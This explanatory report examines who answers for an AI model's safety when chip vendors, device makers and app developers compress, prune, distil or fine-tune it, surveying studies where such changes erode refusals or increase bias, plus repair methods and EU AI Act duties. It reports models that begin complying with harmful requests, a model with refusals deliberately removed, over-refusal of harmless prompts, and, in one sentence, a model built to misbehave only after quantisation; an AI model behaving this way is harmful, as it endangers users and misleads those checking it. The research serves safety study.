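# Who Is Responsible for the Safety of an AI Model After It Is Adapted to Run on a Device

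## How a model travels from its developer to a device

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on a device, such as a phone, a machine or a car, rather than on a remote server. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026) lists its advantages: data stays on the device, server costs fall, and answers come faster and can be tailored to the user. Edge AI also keeps working when the network fails, which is important in a car or at a hospital bedside.

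The model in such a device consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. A developer sets the weights by training the model, using software that feeds it enormous amounts of text, images or sensor recordings and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Developers also train models to behave safely, for example to decline requests for help with a crime. This safety training usually changes the same weights that hold the model's grammar and general knowledge, so a company that changes the weights for another purpose may also change the safety behaviour.

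A model's weights usually change between the developer's release and the device. Adaptation means any change to the model along the way, whether a company compresses it, removes parts, retrains it or fits it to a particular chip. Several companies may each make one of these changes, and several bodies of European Union law affect which of them must make sure the result is safe. These include the AI Act, product safety law, vehicle approval law and product liability law.

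Getting a model onto a device usually involves four kinds of company. The model developer trains the model and releases it, often as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The chip vendor sells the processor and the software that converts models to run on it, and many vendors also publish models that are already converted. The device or vehicle maker picks a model, connects it to microphones, cameras or controls, and sells the product under its own name. The app integrator builds an application that uses the model and often retrains the model on its own data. One company can fill more than one of these roles. Software companies and volunteers also convert models and post them on public sites, the largest of which is Hugging Face.

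### Why devices force the changes

Developers commonly release each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 GB of memory for the weights alone. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about 4 GB. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, sets a minimum of 16 GB of graphics memory for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits and 8 GB at 8 bits. On a phone, the model has to share memory with the operating system and every open app.

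A model needs memory for more than its weights. Google warns developers that its memory figures for the open Gemma 4 models leave out the conversation, which takes up more room as it grows longer. Memory also limits speed, because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token. *Large Models for Small Devices* (Das, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as limited by memory bandwidth, so a model a quarter of the size can answer faster as well as fit in memory. Battery life is another constraint, since even a compressed language model can drain 2 to 5% of a phone's charge per minute of continuous use, according to figures that Maliakkal and colleagues collected.

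### How each technique works

Quantisation, the most common remedy, stores the weights with fewer bits. Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models* compares it to saving an image with fewer colours. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes a 4-bit format from llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. The software divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block one shared scale, s. It then divides each weight by s, rounds the result to the nearest whole number between −8 and 7, and stores only that number, which fits in four bits because there are sixteen possible values.

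Suppose the weight furthest from zero in a block is −0.64. A scale of 0.08 turns it into −8. Another weight in the block, 0.30, becomes 0.30 ÷ 0.08 = 3.75, which rounds to 4. When the model runs, the device multiplies 4 by 0.08 and uses 0.32 instead of the developer's 0.30. A weight of 0.03 becomes 0.375, which rounds to 0. One unusually large weight makes the scale larger, and the rounding coarser, for the other 31 weights in the block. Small blocks lose less precision because a large weight affects fewer others. Each bit that a company removes from the stored weights doubles the rounding step and, in the standard approximation that Kurt gives, roughly quadruples the variance of the error.

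Kurt applied this format to Llama 3.1 8B, shrinking the file from 15,317 to 4,438 MiB (16.1 to 4.7 GB). The result is somewhat larger than the 4 GB that simple multiplication gives, because the scales take space and some parts stay at higher precision. The conversion took about 27 seconds on a 96-core server. Converting a model this way doesn't require the developer's training data, computing budget or help.

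A more careful method is to calibrate the rounding, which means running sample text through the model and protecting the weights that matter most for processing it. Whoever quantises the model chooses the sample. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8* records that the company used a set of news articles for calibration when it compressed a larger Meta model to 8 bits. A more demanding method is quantisation-aware training, in which the developer simulates the rounding during training so that the model learns weights that still work well after rounding. This requires training data and computing power, so it is usually done by the original developer or a company with similar resources.

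Pruning removes weights, or whole parts of the network, that seem to contribute little. The software scores each part, for instance by the size of its weights, and deletes the lowest-scoring parts until the model meets its target size. Unstructured pruning deletes single weights, which leaves gaps that ordinary chips cannot exploit well. Structured pruning removes entire channels or layers, so the result is easier for chips to handle, but it does more damage to the model. When Das and colleagues removed 1% of the channels in one part of Qwen3.5 0.8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, its score on a reading test fell by 16 points from about 94 out of 100. Retraining recovered only part of such losses. Pruning also interfered with quantisation. The cut layers no longer divided evenly into the blocks that the format expects, and the finished files were 21 to 49% larger. A company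 that quantises a model therefore needs to know how the previous company changed it.

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a large one (the teacher). The student trains on the teacher's answers and often on the probabilities behind them, which carry more information than the answers alone. If a teacher gives "brake" 70% and "slow down" 25%, the student learns that the second option was nearly right. The student is a different network with its own weights. What it learns depends on the examples its trainer chose, so it may not learn the teacher's caution in situations outside those examples.

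With early exit, the device takes the output from an intermediate layer of the network and skips the later layers, without changing the model's weights. A network of 32 layers might stop at layer 20 whenever its provisional answer passes a confidence threshold. The device therefore runs a shallower model for some inputs than for others, and whoever sets the threshold controls how often this happens.

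Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The usual method for small budgets, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA can train two grids of 4,096 by 8, which together hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A variant called QLoRA attaches the added weights to a model already compressed to 4 bits per weight. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of developers' discussions on Hugging Face, found that discussions of fine-tuning focus on smaller models, because more people have the hardware to retrain them. Smaller models are also the most likely to end up on devices.

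The last step is compilation, which translates the model into instructions for one particular chip. The chip limits the choices available. Das and colleagues cite a microcontroller that ran an 8-bit model in real time but had no native instructions for 4-bit arithmetic. File conversion can also go wrong without any sign. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) examined 305 files in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and found that 26 lacked a setting that governs how the program splits text into tokens. In one model family, the program used a generic rule instead and split 6 to 8% of the tokens in its prompts differently. More than half of the 26 files still worked.

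### Who does the adapting

Some developers compress their own models. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* announces versions of Gemma 4 that went through quantisation-aware training, including a format for phones that stores some parts of the model at 2 bits. E4B, one of the two phone-sized models, needs 17.9 GB at 16 bits, 4.5 GB at 4 bits and 2.5 GB in the phone format. Because Google both trained the model and compressed it, it could test the compressed version against the original. But Google also publishes uncompressed weights from the same process so that others can convert them into other formats.

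Chip vendors also adapt other companies' models. Qualcomm, whose processors run many Android phones, keeps a catalogue of more than 175 pre-optimised models. One entry, Qualcomm's *Qwen3-8B*, offers Alibaba's 8-billion-weight open model in eleven builds for six chips, including phone, laptop and car processors. All eleven use 4 bits for the weights and 16 for the intermediate results. Customers can also run their own fine-tuned weights through Qualcomm's tools, which then compress a version of the model that neither Qualcomm nor Alibaba trained. The entry lists response speeds (about 16 tokens per second on the newest phone chip) and prohibited uses, including law enforcement, employment and critical infrastructure. It reports no safety results, such as how often the 4-bit model declines harmful requests compared with the original.

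Carmakers and their suppliers do the heaviest adaptation of driving models for cars. NVIDIA offers an open family of these models, called Alpamayo, which take in camera video and produce a planned path with a written explanation. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes them as teachers that stay in the data centre. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion weights and used about 76 GB of memory in a test with seven cameras, but the in-car computer that NVIDIA sells for this purpose has 64 GB. Carmakers and suppliers are meant to distil a smaller student, quantise it and run it in the vehicle, under a licence that permits commercial use. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027. NVIDIA will not have trained the network that steers such a car, although it will have supplied the teacher, the recipes and the chip.

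A good deal of adapting happens outside these companies. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found a new layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. In the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages models for local use, had 16.4% of downloads of models less than a year old, more than any other publisher. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had 9.6%. According to a more recent Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised builds, is the third-largest source of derivative models on the site.

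These publishers vary widely in what they check. Neural Magic, a software firm, compressed Meta's model to 8 bits. Its *Meta Llama 3.1 8B FP8* (2024) reports an average of 65.90 on a set of general tests, against 66.47 for the original. This comparison is useful, but averages can mislead. One model that Das and colleagues pruned and retrained still scored 71% on a set of yes-or-no questions by giving the same answer to 97 questions out of 100.

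Patodiya found that none of the public libraries she examined documented any functional test of their files. Seven of the 305 Ollama files were useless for her coding tasks. Six solved none of the 164 problems, and the seventh solved six, though all seven ran without crashing and produced text at normal speed. She rebuilt five of them from the developers' original weights and got identical contents each time, so the files were not corrupted. The uncalibrated recipe had failed on those models. For one of them, adding calibration raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 at three of the four failing compression levels. The failure rate was low, and all seven files were heavily compressed versions of small models, but those are the models a cheap device needs. Faults this severe are also the easiest to notice. A model that still writes good code but has become more likely to give dangerous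 advice would pass Patodiya's test.

### One model, four companies

An invented case, with companies A to D, brings these practices together.

| Company | Role | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Model developer | Trains an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens and releases the weights |
| B | Chip vendor | Quantises A's model to 4 bits, compiles it for its own chip and publishes the result |
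| C | Device or vehicle maker | Builds B's version into a home assistant, a bedside medical monitor or a car |
| D | App integrator | Fine-tunes the model for an app that runs on C's device |

Each company has different information about the model and its use. A knows how it trained the model and has probably tested the 16-bit version at length, but it may never learn that C's product exists. B has both the 16-bit and the 4-bit weights and can compare them, but it does not know whether a customer will use the chip in a kitchen or on a hospital ward. C knows the product and its users but may know little about how B rounded the weights. D changes the model's behaviour after C has finished its tests. D might attach a LoRA add-on to the 4-bit model, or fine-tune A's original weights and run them through B's tools, and the two methods can produce models that behave differently.

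Suppose C has built the medical monitor, and D's app summarises the night's readings for the morning nurse. One morning the summary omits a fall in the patient's oxygen level, and the patient comes to harm. A's model may have been prone to such omissions from the start. B's rounding may have made them more frequent, D's fine-tuning on short, tidy summaries may have trained the model to omit awkward details, or C may have designed a screen that hides the raw readings. Two of these causes could easily have combined. Finding out would require running the same night's data through A's original, B's version and D's version, and it is possible that no company in the chain has all three.

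### Three ways to answer for safety

The question of which of the four "answers for" the monitor's safety combines three questions, and each can have a different answer under the law.

Before a product reaches anyone, some company has to test some version of the model and act on what it finds. Suppliers near the start of the chain tend to leave this work to companies further along. The model card (the information sheet published with a model) for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) tells developers that building the model into a system "requires additional testing using use-case-specific data", and calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility". This is sound engineering advice, since nobody can test a student model before it exists, but it does not settle which company must do which test.

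The duty to inform requires a company to tell the next company, or an authority, how it trained or changed the model, what it tested, and which weaknesses it knows of. If B doesn't mention that it calibrated the model on news articles, C cannot plan sensible trials for the monitor. Companies usually provide this information in model cards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that the cards become shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text as people adapt one model from another.

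Liability arises after harm has occurred and determines who must compensate the injured patient. It does not necessarily follow from the other two. C might carry out every test the law requires and still owe compensation because the monitor was defective. A might have to give the next company a full account of the model but have no duty to test the monitor. B, whose rounding changed nearly every weight in the model, might have fewer duties of any kind than C or D.

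## What compression and architectural change do to safety

A company that compresses a model usually checks afterwards whether the model still works well. That check would also cover safety if safety fell only when general quality fell. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that assumption on six open models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights, comparing 45 quantised versions each with the least compressed version of the same model. Some versions used llama.cpp formats, from 8 bits down to 2, and others used AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use calibration.

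Kadadekar scored each version's ordinary answers for coherence and similarity to reference answers, then gave it safety tests that included plainly harmful requests. In nine versions, quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. A tenth version narrowly missed the limit on quality. The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points after compression with GPTQ while its similarity score rose by 8. Under the same method, the refusal rate of Microsoft's Phi-2 fell by 55 points and its similarity score rose by 3, so a company that looked only at quality would have approved both models.

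Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions fell into this group. The llama.cpp formats did much better. At 5 bits and above, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in every model. The common 4-bit format stayed within the same range, although one of its six versions failed Kadadekar's overall safety check. These smaller figures come from a language model that labelled each answer as a refusal or not. By the same method, the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, so the counting method affects the size of the loss but doesn't account for all of it. A second labelling model agreed with the first on 90% of 11,470 answers, and its labels kept all ten dangerous versions in the dangerous group.

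Kadadekar also looked for a quality measure that could replace a safety test, and found none. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. The wording of refusals provided a warning sign that takes less work to check. An intact model tends to begin its refusals with the same few phrases, whereas the damaged versions began theirs in more varied ways. A score based on this change flagged all ten dangerous versions and placed 23 of the 45 versions in a low-risk group. However, Kadadekar tuned the score on those same 45 versions and warns that it would need to be recalibrated for other models and formats.

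### The choice of method and sample text

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the choices a company makes when compressing a model. They compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with four methods each and measured the share of harmful instructions the compressed models carried out. Before compression, Llama carried out 0.3% and Gemma 9.2%.

Three of the methods (AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA) retrain the model on example conversations. Chen and colleagues tried three sets of only ten examples each. The first contained harmless chats, the second innocent-looking instructions with answers that encourage the model to obey, and the third harmful questions with harmful answers. The table gives the share of harmful instructions that the 4-bit Llama then carried out.

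| Method | Harmless examples | Indirectly harmful examples | Openly harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Even harmless examples weakened safety considerably, and tests of general quality did little to reveal it. The LLM-QAT version that carried out 16.9% of the harmful instructions scored 6.71 on a standard conversation test, slightly above the original model's 6.65.

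AWQ involves no retraining, so Chen and colleagues tested it instead by changing how randomly the model picks its next word. This weakens the safety of an uncompressed model too. Under one setting, the 16-bit Llama carried out 25.1% of the harmful instructions and the 4-bit AWQ version carried out 42.4%. Under another, the figures were 29.8% and 37.1%. Compression therefore made the model more likely to carry out harmful instructions, but by much less than a comparison with the original 0.3% would suggest.

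Going from 8 bits to 4 had little effect. With harmless examples, QLoRA produced 41.7% at 8 bits and 42.3% at 4, and LLM-QAT 15.1% and 16.9%, so the retraining probably did most of the damage. Below 4 bits the rounding itself also did damage, and QLoRA's figure rose to 67.3% at 3 bits and 82.0% at 2. These results suggest that, in the invented chain of companies, C would learn more from knowing which method B used and whether B retrained the model on anything than from a description such as "A's model at 4 bits".

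### Bias at 3 bits

Safe behaviour includes admitting when a question has no answer, as well as refusing harmful requests. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested this with 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question might mention a pensioner and a student on a computer course and ask which of them struggled, without giving any clue. The right answer is always that one cannot tell. The study put every question to three models five times at each of five precisions (16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits), which gave 911,100 answers.

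They then took the questions on which a 16-bit model had never chosen the stereotype and measured what share drew at least one stereotyped answer after compression. At 8 bits, the share was under 1% for all three models. At 4 bits, it was 2.2% for Qwen2.5 7B, 3.4% for Phi-3.5-mini and 5.6% for Mistral 7B. At 3 bits, it rose to 6.0%, 21.1% and 17.7%, in the same order.

This way of counting exaggerates the harm somewhat, because questions that start at zero can only get worse. On questions that had always drawn the stereotype, the rate of stereotyped answers fell from 96% to 71% at 3 bits. Across all questions, however, stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and correct "unknown" answers fell from 76% to 63%.

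Developers often judge a compressed model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Checking perplexity would have revealed one of the three failures at 3 bits, since Phi's rose by 83%. Mistral's rose by only 10%, although it now gave stereotyped answers to nearly 18% of the questions it had previously answered without bias.

### Whether small models suffer more

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* that small models, which phones and cheap devices need, lose more safety than large ones when compressed. They gave 100 harmful prompts to three models with fewer than 4 billion weights and three with 7 to 8 billion, before and after quantisation and pruning. In one example, the full version of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model declined to write a phishing email to bank customers, but the 4-bit version wrote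 it.

Li and colleagues report how many prompts changed outcome in total and how many changed from refusal to compliance. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the number that changed from compliance to refusal, which the table lists as refusals gained.

| Model | 4 bits: refusals lost | 4 bits: refusals gained | 20% pruned: refusals lost | 20% pruned: refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
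| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The two Llama models offer the best support for the claim that smaller models lose more safety when compressed. After 20% pruning, the small one lost 14 refusals and the large one lost 4. Across all six models, the pattern is weak. At 4 bits, the small models lost 6.3 refusals on average and the larger ones lost 5.0, but a sample of 100 prompts is too small to show whether that difference is real. Gemma, with 2 billion weights, held up better than Mistral, with 7 billion. A maker therefore can't tell from a model's size alone whether it will be safe after compression.

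When compressed to 4 bits, Llama 3.2 1B refused more of these prompts than before. Some of this increase may be false, because the software counted any answer containing words such as "dangerous" or "illegal" as a refusal, and a model can give harmful instructions along with a warning. Even so, many of the changes look more like a mix of gains and losses than a steady decline, and counting only the losses would hide this.

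The same small Llama's refusal rate fell 62 points in Kadadekar's test of AWQ, another 4-bit method. Li and colleagues used a different 4-bit method, different prompts and a different way of detecting refusals, so the two results are not directly comparable. But a gap this wide fits the evidence from Chen and colleagues that the number of bits alone is a poor predictor of safety.

### Why refusals might be fragile

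The usual explanation for these losses is that refusals depend on small differences in the weights, which rounding can erase. Developers add most safety training late, and it adjusts the existing weights only slightly. In the earlier example of a 4-bit block, the scale was 0.08. Suppose safety training moved one weight in that block from 0.30 to 0.33. Dividing by 0.08 gives 3.75 and 4.125, which both round to 4, so the compressed model stores the same number for that weight as it would have without safety training.

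Rounding can also exaggerate a difference. Weights of 0.35 and 0.37 scale to 4.375 and 4.625, which round to 4 and 5, so a gap of 0.02 becomes 0.08 when they are scaled back. A model has billions of weights, and its behaviour after compression depends on the combined effect of these rounding errors. This would explain why the same operation makes one model refuse less and another refuse more.

Pruning threatens safety more directly. If refusals rely on weights that contribute little to ordinary text, pruning can remove those weights and the model will still write well. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* cites earlier work in which removing as little as 3% of a model's parameters compromised its safety. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) built hybrids of matched models and found that refusals were concentrated in the layers' MLP weights, which process each token separately.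 Layers 8 to 11 ranked as the most important group in all six searches.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tested whether a model's refusals are easier to remove when they depend on a small number of neurons. During fine-tuning, they gradually deleted the neurons on which refusals depended most and trained the model to refuse with those that remained. The resulting models kept their refusals much better when someone later pruned them on purpose, which suggests that concentration was part of the problem.

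It is less clear that the same mechanism explains the losses from quantisation. Kadadekar examined the internals of 17 of the tested models and found that the neurons most sensitive to harmful prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true in the safe versions as well as the dangerous ones. The internal direction that researchers associate with refusal also barely changed in any version, including those that had stopped refusing. Testing the models with harmful prompts revealed which versions were dangerous, but inspecting their weights did not.

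### When compression leaves safety intact

Some experiments find hardly any loss of safety. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, gave 313 forbidden requests to six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and used a separate model to score the answers for harm. Between 16 and 4 bits, the share of harmful answers fell from 20.4% to 18.8% for Qwen3 1.7B and from 6.7% to 5.4% for Qwen3 8B. It did not change for Qwen3 4B (4.8%) or Gemma 2 9B (2.2%). The declines are small (five answers out of 313 for the 1.7B model), so these results are weak evidence that compression improves safety, but better evidence that 4-bit quantisation need not harm it.

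One of the six models came from a publisher who had edited out its refusals. At 4 bits, its rate of harmful answers fell from 90.4% to 87.5%, and it became somewhat better at distinguishing dangerous prompts from safe ones internally. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that the edit was precise and that rounding blurred it, as it can blur safety training. Earlier work that they summarise also found uneven effects, and moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

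Researchers can estimate which words a model is close to using before it writes its first word. In three Qwen models, 4-bit quantisation brought words that signal compliance closer to being used when the prompt was dangerous, even though the final answers were no worse. This may mean that the models had a smaller safety margin against harder prompts, but the study doesn't show that they would fail on them.

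Pruning can also improve safety if a company sets out to do so. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method that removes the parts of a network that promote unsafe answers, and reports that one model's refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes software that keeps the parts that support refusals when a prompt looks hostile. With 30% pruning, refusal rates were up to 50% higher than under a standard method that used the same amount of computing. In both cases the people doing the pruning measured safety and made it a goal, steps that ordinary pruning software does not include.

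### Early exit

*Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the University of California, Riverside, found that early exit can affect a model's safety. A company could reasonably fail to expect this, because early exit leaves every weight as the developer set it. The study tested vision-language models, which combine an image encoder (a network that turns a picture into numbers) with a language model that processes those numbers alongside the user's text. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder has 24 layers, and the language model normally receives the output of the second-to-last. The researchers passed on the output of earlier layers instead. They paired harmless pictures with harmful requests, so only the text was harmful.

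The related model LLaVA-NeXT declined when it was shown a picture of cars and asked how to make a gun. It began to give instructions when the encoder stopped at layer 10 or 11. The next table gives averages for LLaVA-1.5. The harmful-answer figures come from 100 test prompts, and the accuracy figures come from ordinary questions about pictures.

| Where the encoder stops | Harmful answers | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
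|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 to 8 | 75.4% | 24.8% |
| Layers 9 to 16 | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| Layers 17 to 24 | 48.5% | 74.1% |

The top row has little practical importance because no manufacturer would ship a product that misreads three pictures in four. The bottom row is more worrying because a model that skips only the last few layers still interprets most pictures correctly, but it gave harmful answers to almost half of the prompts.

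Bachu and colleagues attribute this to the safety training, in which the language model learned to refuse while receiving the output of only one layer. The output of any other layer differed from what it had received in that training. When they repeated the safety training with the output of the earlier layers, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 64.6% to 38.0% on these prompts and from 50.6% to 10.5% on another test set. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. This remedy works layer by layer, so whoever trains the model has to know at which layer the device will stop.

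A language model may tolerate early exit better than an image encoder does. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, read out Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers at intermediate layers and found that it refused nearly all malicious requests from about layer 20 onwards. But after fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, these early refusals largely disappeared. In the worst case, the model refused fewer than 20% of malicious requests even at layer 30. An exit point that was safe when C tested the device could therefore become unsafe after D fine-tunes the model.

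### Layer removal

A company can also delete layers permanently. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts before the cut and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

This kind of damage is hard to miss because the models also lost almost all their ability to do arithmetic problems and to call other software correctly. Nobody would sell them in that state. Companies normally follow pruning with a short round of retraining, which determines how much safety comes back. Dhoka and colleagues had each original model write the answers used to retrain its pruned copy, and varied how much of the retraining data concerned safety.

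The choice of practice mix made a large difference for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B. The original model refused 97% of unsafe prompts, but also 51% of harmless ones that sounded alarming, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. A mix with an equal share of safety examples restored both the refusal of unsafe prompts and the excessive caution. A mix with no safety examples produced a model that refused only 6% of the harmless prompts, but also only 50% of the unsafe ones.

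A single safety score can hide the difference. Dhoka and colleagues averaged the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The original Qwen scores 73% on this measure, and the version without safety practice scores 72%. A company that receives only these averages cannot tell that the second version complies with half of the unsafe requests.

### What a distilled student inherits

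A distilled student may inherit the teacher's caution, lose caution of its own, or pick up habits that no one intended to pass on.

*Imprinting* (2026) tested whether a student model picks up its teacher's attitude to risk from ordinary work. One teacher tended to accept a risk of harm to people to get a task done, and another tended to avoid it. Both gave correct answers to the same reasoning and knowledge questions, but the students trained on those answers moved in opposite directions, each towards its own teacher, even when teacher and student came from different model families. Checking the answers for correctness would not have revealed the difference.

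Other behaviors transfer less easily. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers gave teacher models a narrow rule to refuse whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, and the teachers followed it almost perfectly. Student models trained only on the teacher's written answers learned little of the rule, while those trained on the probabilities behind the answers could learn considerably more. A rare rule appears in a teacher's answers only if the training examples happen to call for it, whereas a general tendency shows up in nearly everything the teacher writes.

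Distillation can weaken the safety training that many student models already have. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distilling on harmless tasks made students better at those tasks but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The template, the fixed text that the trainer wraps around each example, made this loss of safety worse. Trainers can also use distillation to teach refusals directly. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students became safer without copying the excessive refusals.

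When a carmaker distils a driving model from a larger one, the larger model's test results do not carry over. The smaller model may be safer or less safe, depending on the training examples, the method and even the formatting the carmaker chose.

### From chat tests to cars and monitors

Most of these experiments count refusals by chat models. This is a sensible test for a home assistant that a teenager might ask for dangerous instructions. It is much less informative about the medical monitor, whose summary left out a fall in oxygen, because nobody asked that model to do anything harmful. A model that refuses every harmful request could make the same omission. The findings on bias are more relevant to the monitor, since they concern a model that gives a confident answer when it should express uncertainty.

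A driving model has no harmful requests to refuse, so its safety depends on other things, such as whether it detects a cyclist at dusk, how early it brakes and how it behaves when a camera is dirty. None of the experiments described here measured any of this after compression. Li and colleagues list autonomous vehicles among the places where compressed models run, but they tested only chat models. The closest result is that LLaVA lost accuracy when its image encoder stopped early, which shows that this kind of shortcut can damage perception. But answering questions about photographs is very different from driving a car.

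The test conditions also differ from those on a finished device. Rath and Maliakkal ran their models on Apple computers, and Dhoka and colleagues used laptop and data-centre graphics cards. A result for GPTQ on a graphics card may not hold for a build made for a phone chip, such as one of Qualcomm's. The models are older than those a manufacturer would choose today. Chen and colleagues' main results come from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Kadadekar's largest model had about 7 billion weights.

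Laboratory figures could overstate or understate the harm that models do in the world. Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether the answers to unsafe prompts would have helped someone with bad intentions, and a very small model may well get the instructions wrong. But Kadadekar's tests used single requests in English, while real users can rephrase, persist and switch languages. A malicious publisher can even design a model to misbehave only after someone quantises it.

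### What it costs to repair a model

Some of the damage can be reversed with few resources. Chen and colleagues propose a repair method, Q-resafe, in which the original and compressed models answer the same prompts. The method then trains the compressed model to assign higher probability to the original's answers than to its own. To protect general quality, it changes only the weights that matter most for safety. It finds these by multiplying each weight by a measure of how much the model's error changes when that weight changes.

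A 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat that QLoRA had compressed with harmless examples carried out 42.2% of harmful instructions before a safety repair and 1.8% after it. The repair adjusted the top 60% of the weights and took 1.2 hours on one graphics processor. Adjusting every weight took 2.1 hours and lowered the share to 1.6%, while adjusting only the top 20% took half an hour and lowered it to 13.9%. The repair could not fully undo the effect of harmful examples. When the compression data included openly harmful conversations, the share Llama carried out after repair was still up to 13.6 percentage points higher than the original model's. At 2 bits, the repaired model carried out 12.4% of harmful instructions even when the examples were harmless.

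Q-realign, from Tan and colleagues, uses quantisation to repair safety damage from fine-tuning. They first train a simple classifier on each layer of the original model to separate harmless from malicious requests. When they compress the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, they aim to choose rounding settings that keep its internal values for harmless requests nearly the same and move those for malicious requests back to the side of the classifier's boundary where the model refuses.

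Q-realign was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat after the model had been fine-tuned on data with between 0% and 20% harmful examples. Without repair, the model gave harmful answers to 37.3% of test requests on average. Q-realign reduced this to 7.6%, and the best competing method reduced it to 12.7%. Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell only from 47.9% to 47.2%. Q-realign needed 7 GB of graphics memory and took about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a gaming card, while the fine-tuning had taken 14.5 hours on a professional card.

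A small company can afford these costs, but a low harmful score does not prove that a repair worked. The Qwen experiment showed that a model can also become safer by refusing harmless requests, so the company has to test for both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. It also needs a suitable model to work from. Q-resafe works best with the original uncompressed model, although another well-behaved model can replace it. Q-realign needs a safety-trained original to train its classifiers. In the invented chain, D could repair its app's model if A's release is still available and D knows which version B started from.

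## When the AI Act treats a model's modifier as its provider

B's 4-bit version of A's model may refuse far fewer harmful requests than the original, and an ordinary quality check may not reveal the drop. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models and another for the systems that companies build around them. Under the rules for models, B has duties only if it counts as the provider of the model it compressed. A separate test applies to companies that change a finished system, such as C's medical monitor.

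### What a model's provider owes

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

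Training a typical language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the weight should change. A's model has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³, operations. This is about seven times the Commission's mark.

The computing threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much computing went into it. The same probably holds for a model that only drives a car, even if it explains its decisions in words. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

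Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information to companies that build the model into their systems. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

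These duties are mostly about paperwork. A's documentation must describe how A tested the model and the results, but Article 53 does not prescribe any safety test for A to run or any result for the model to achieve.

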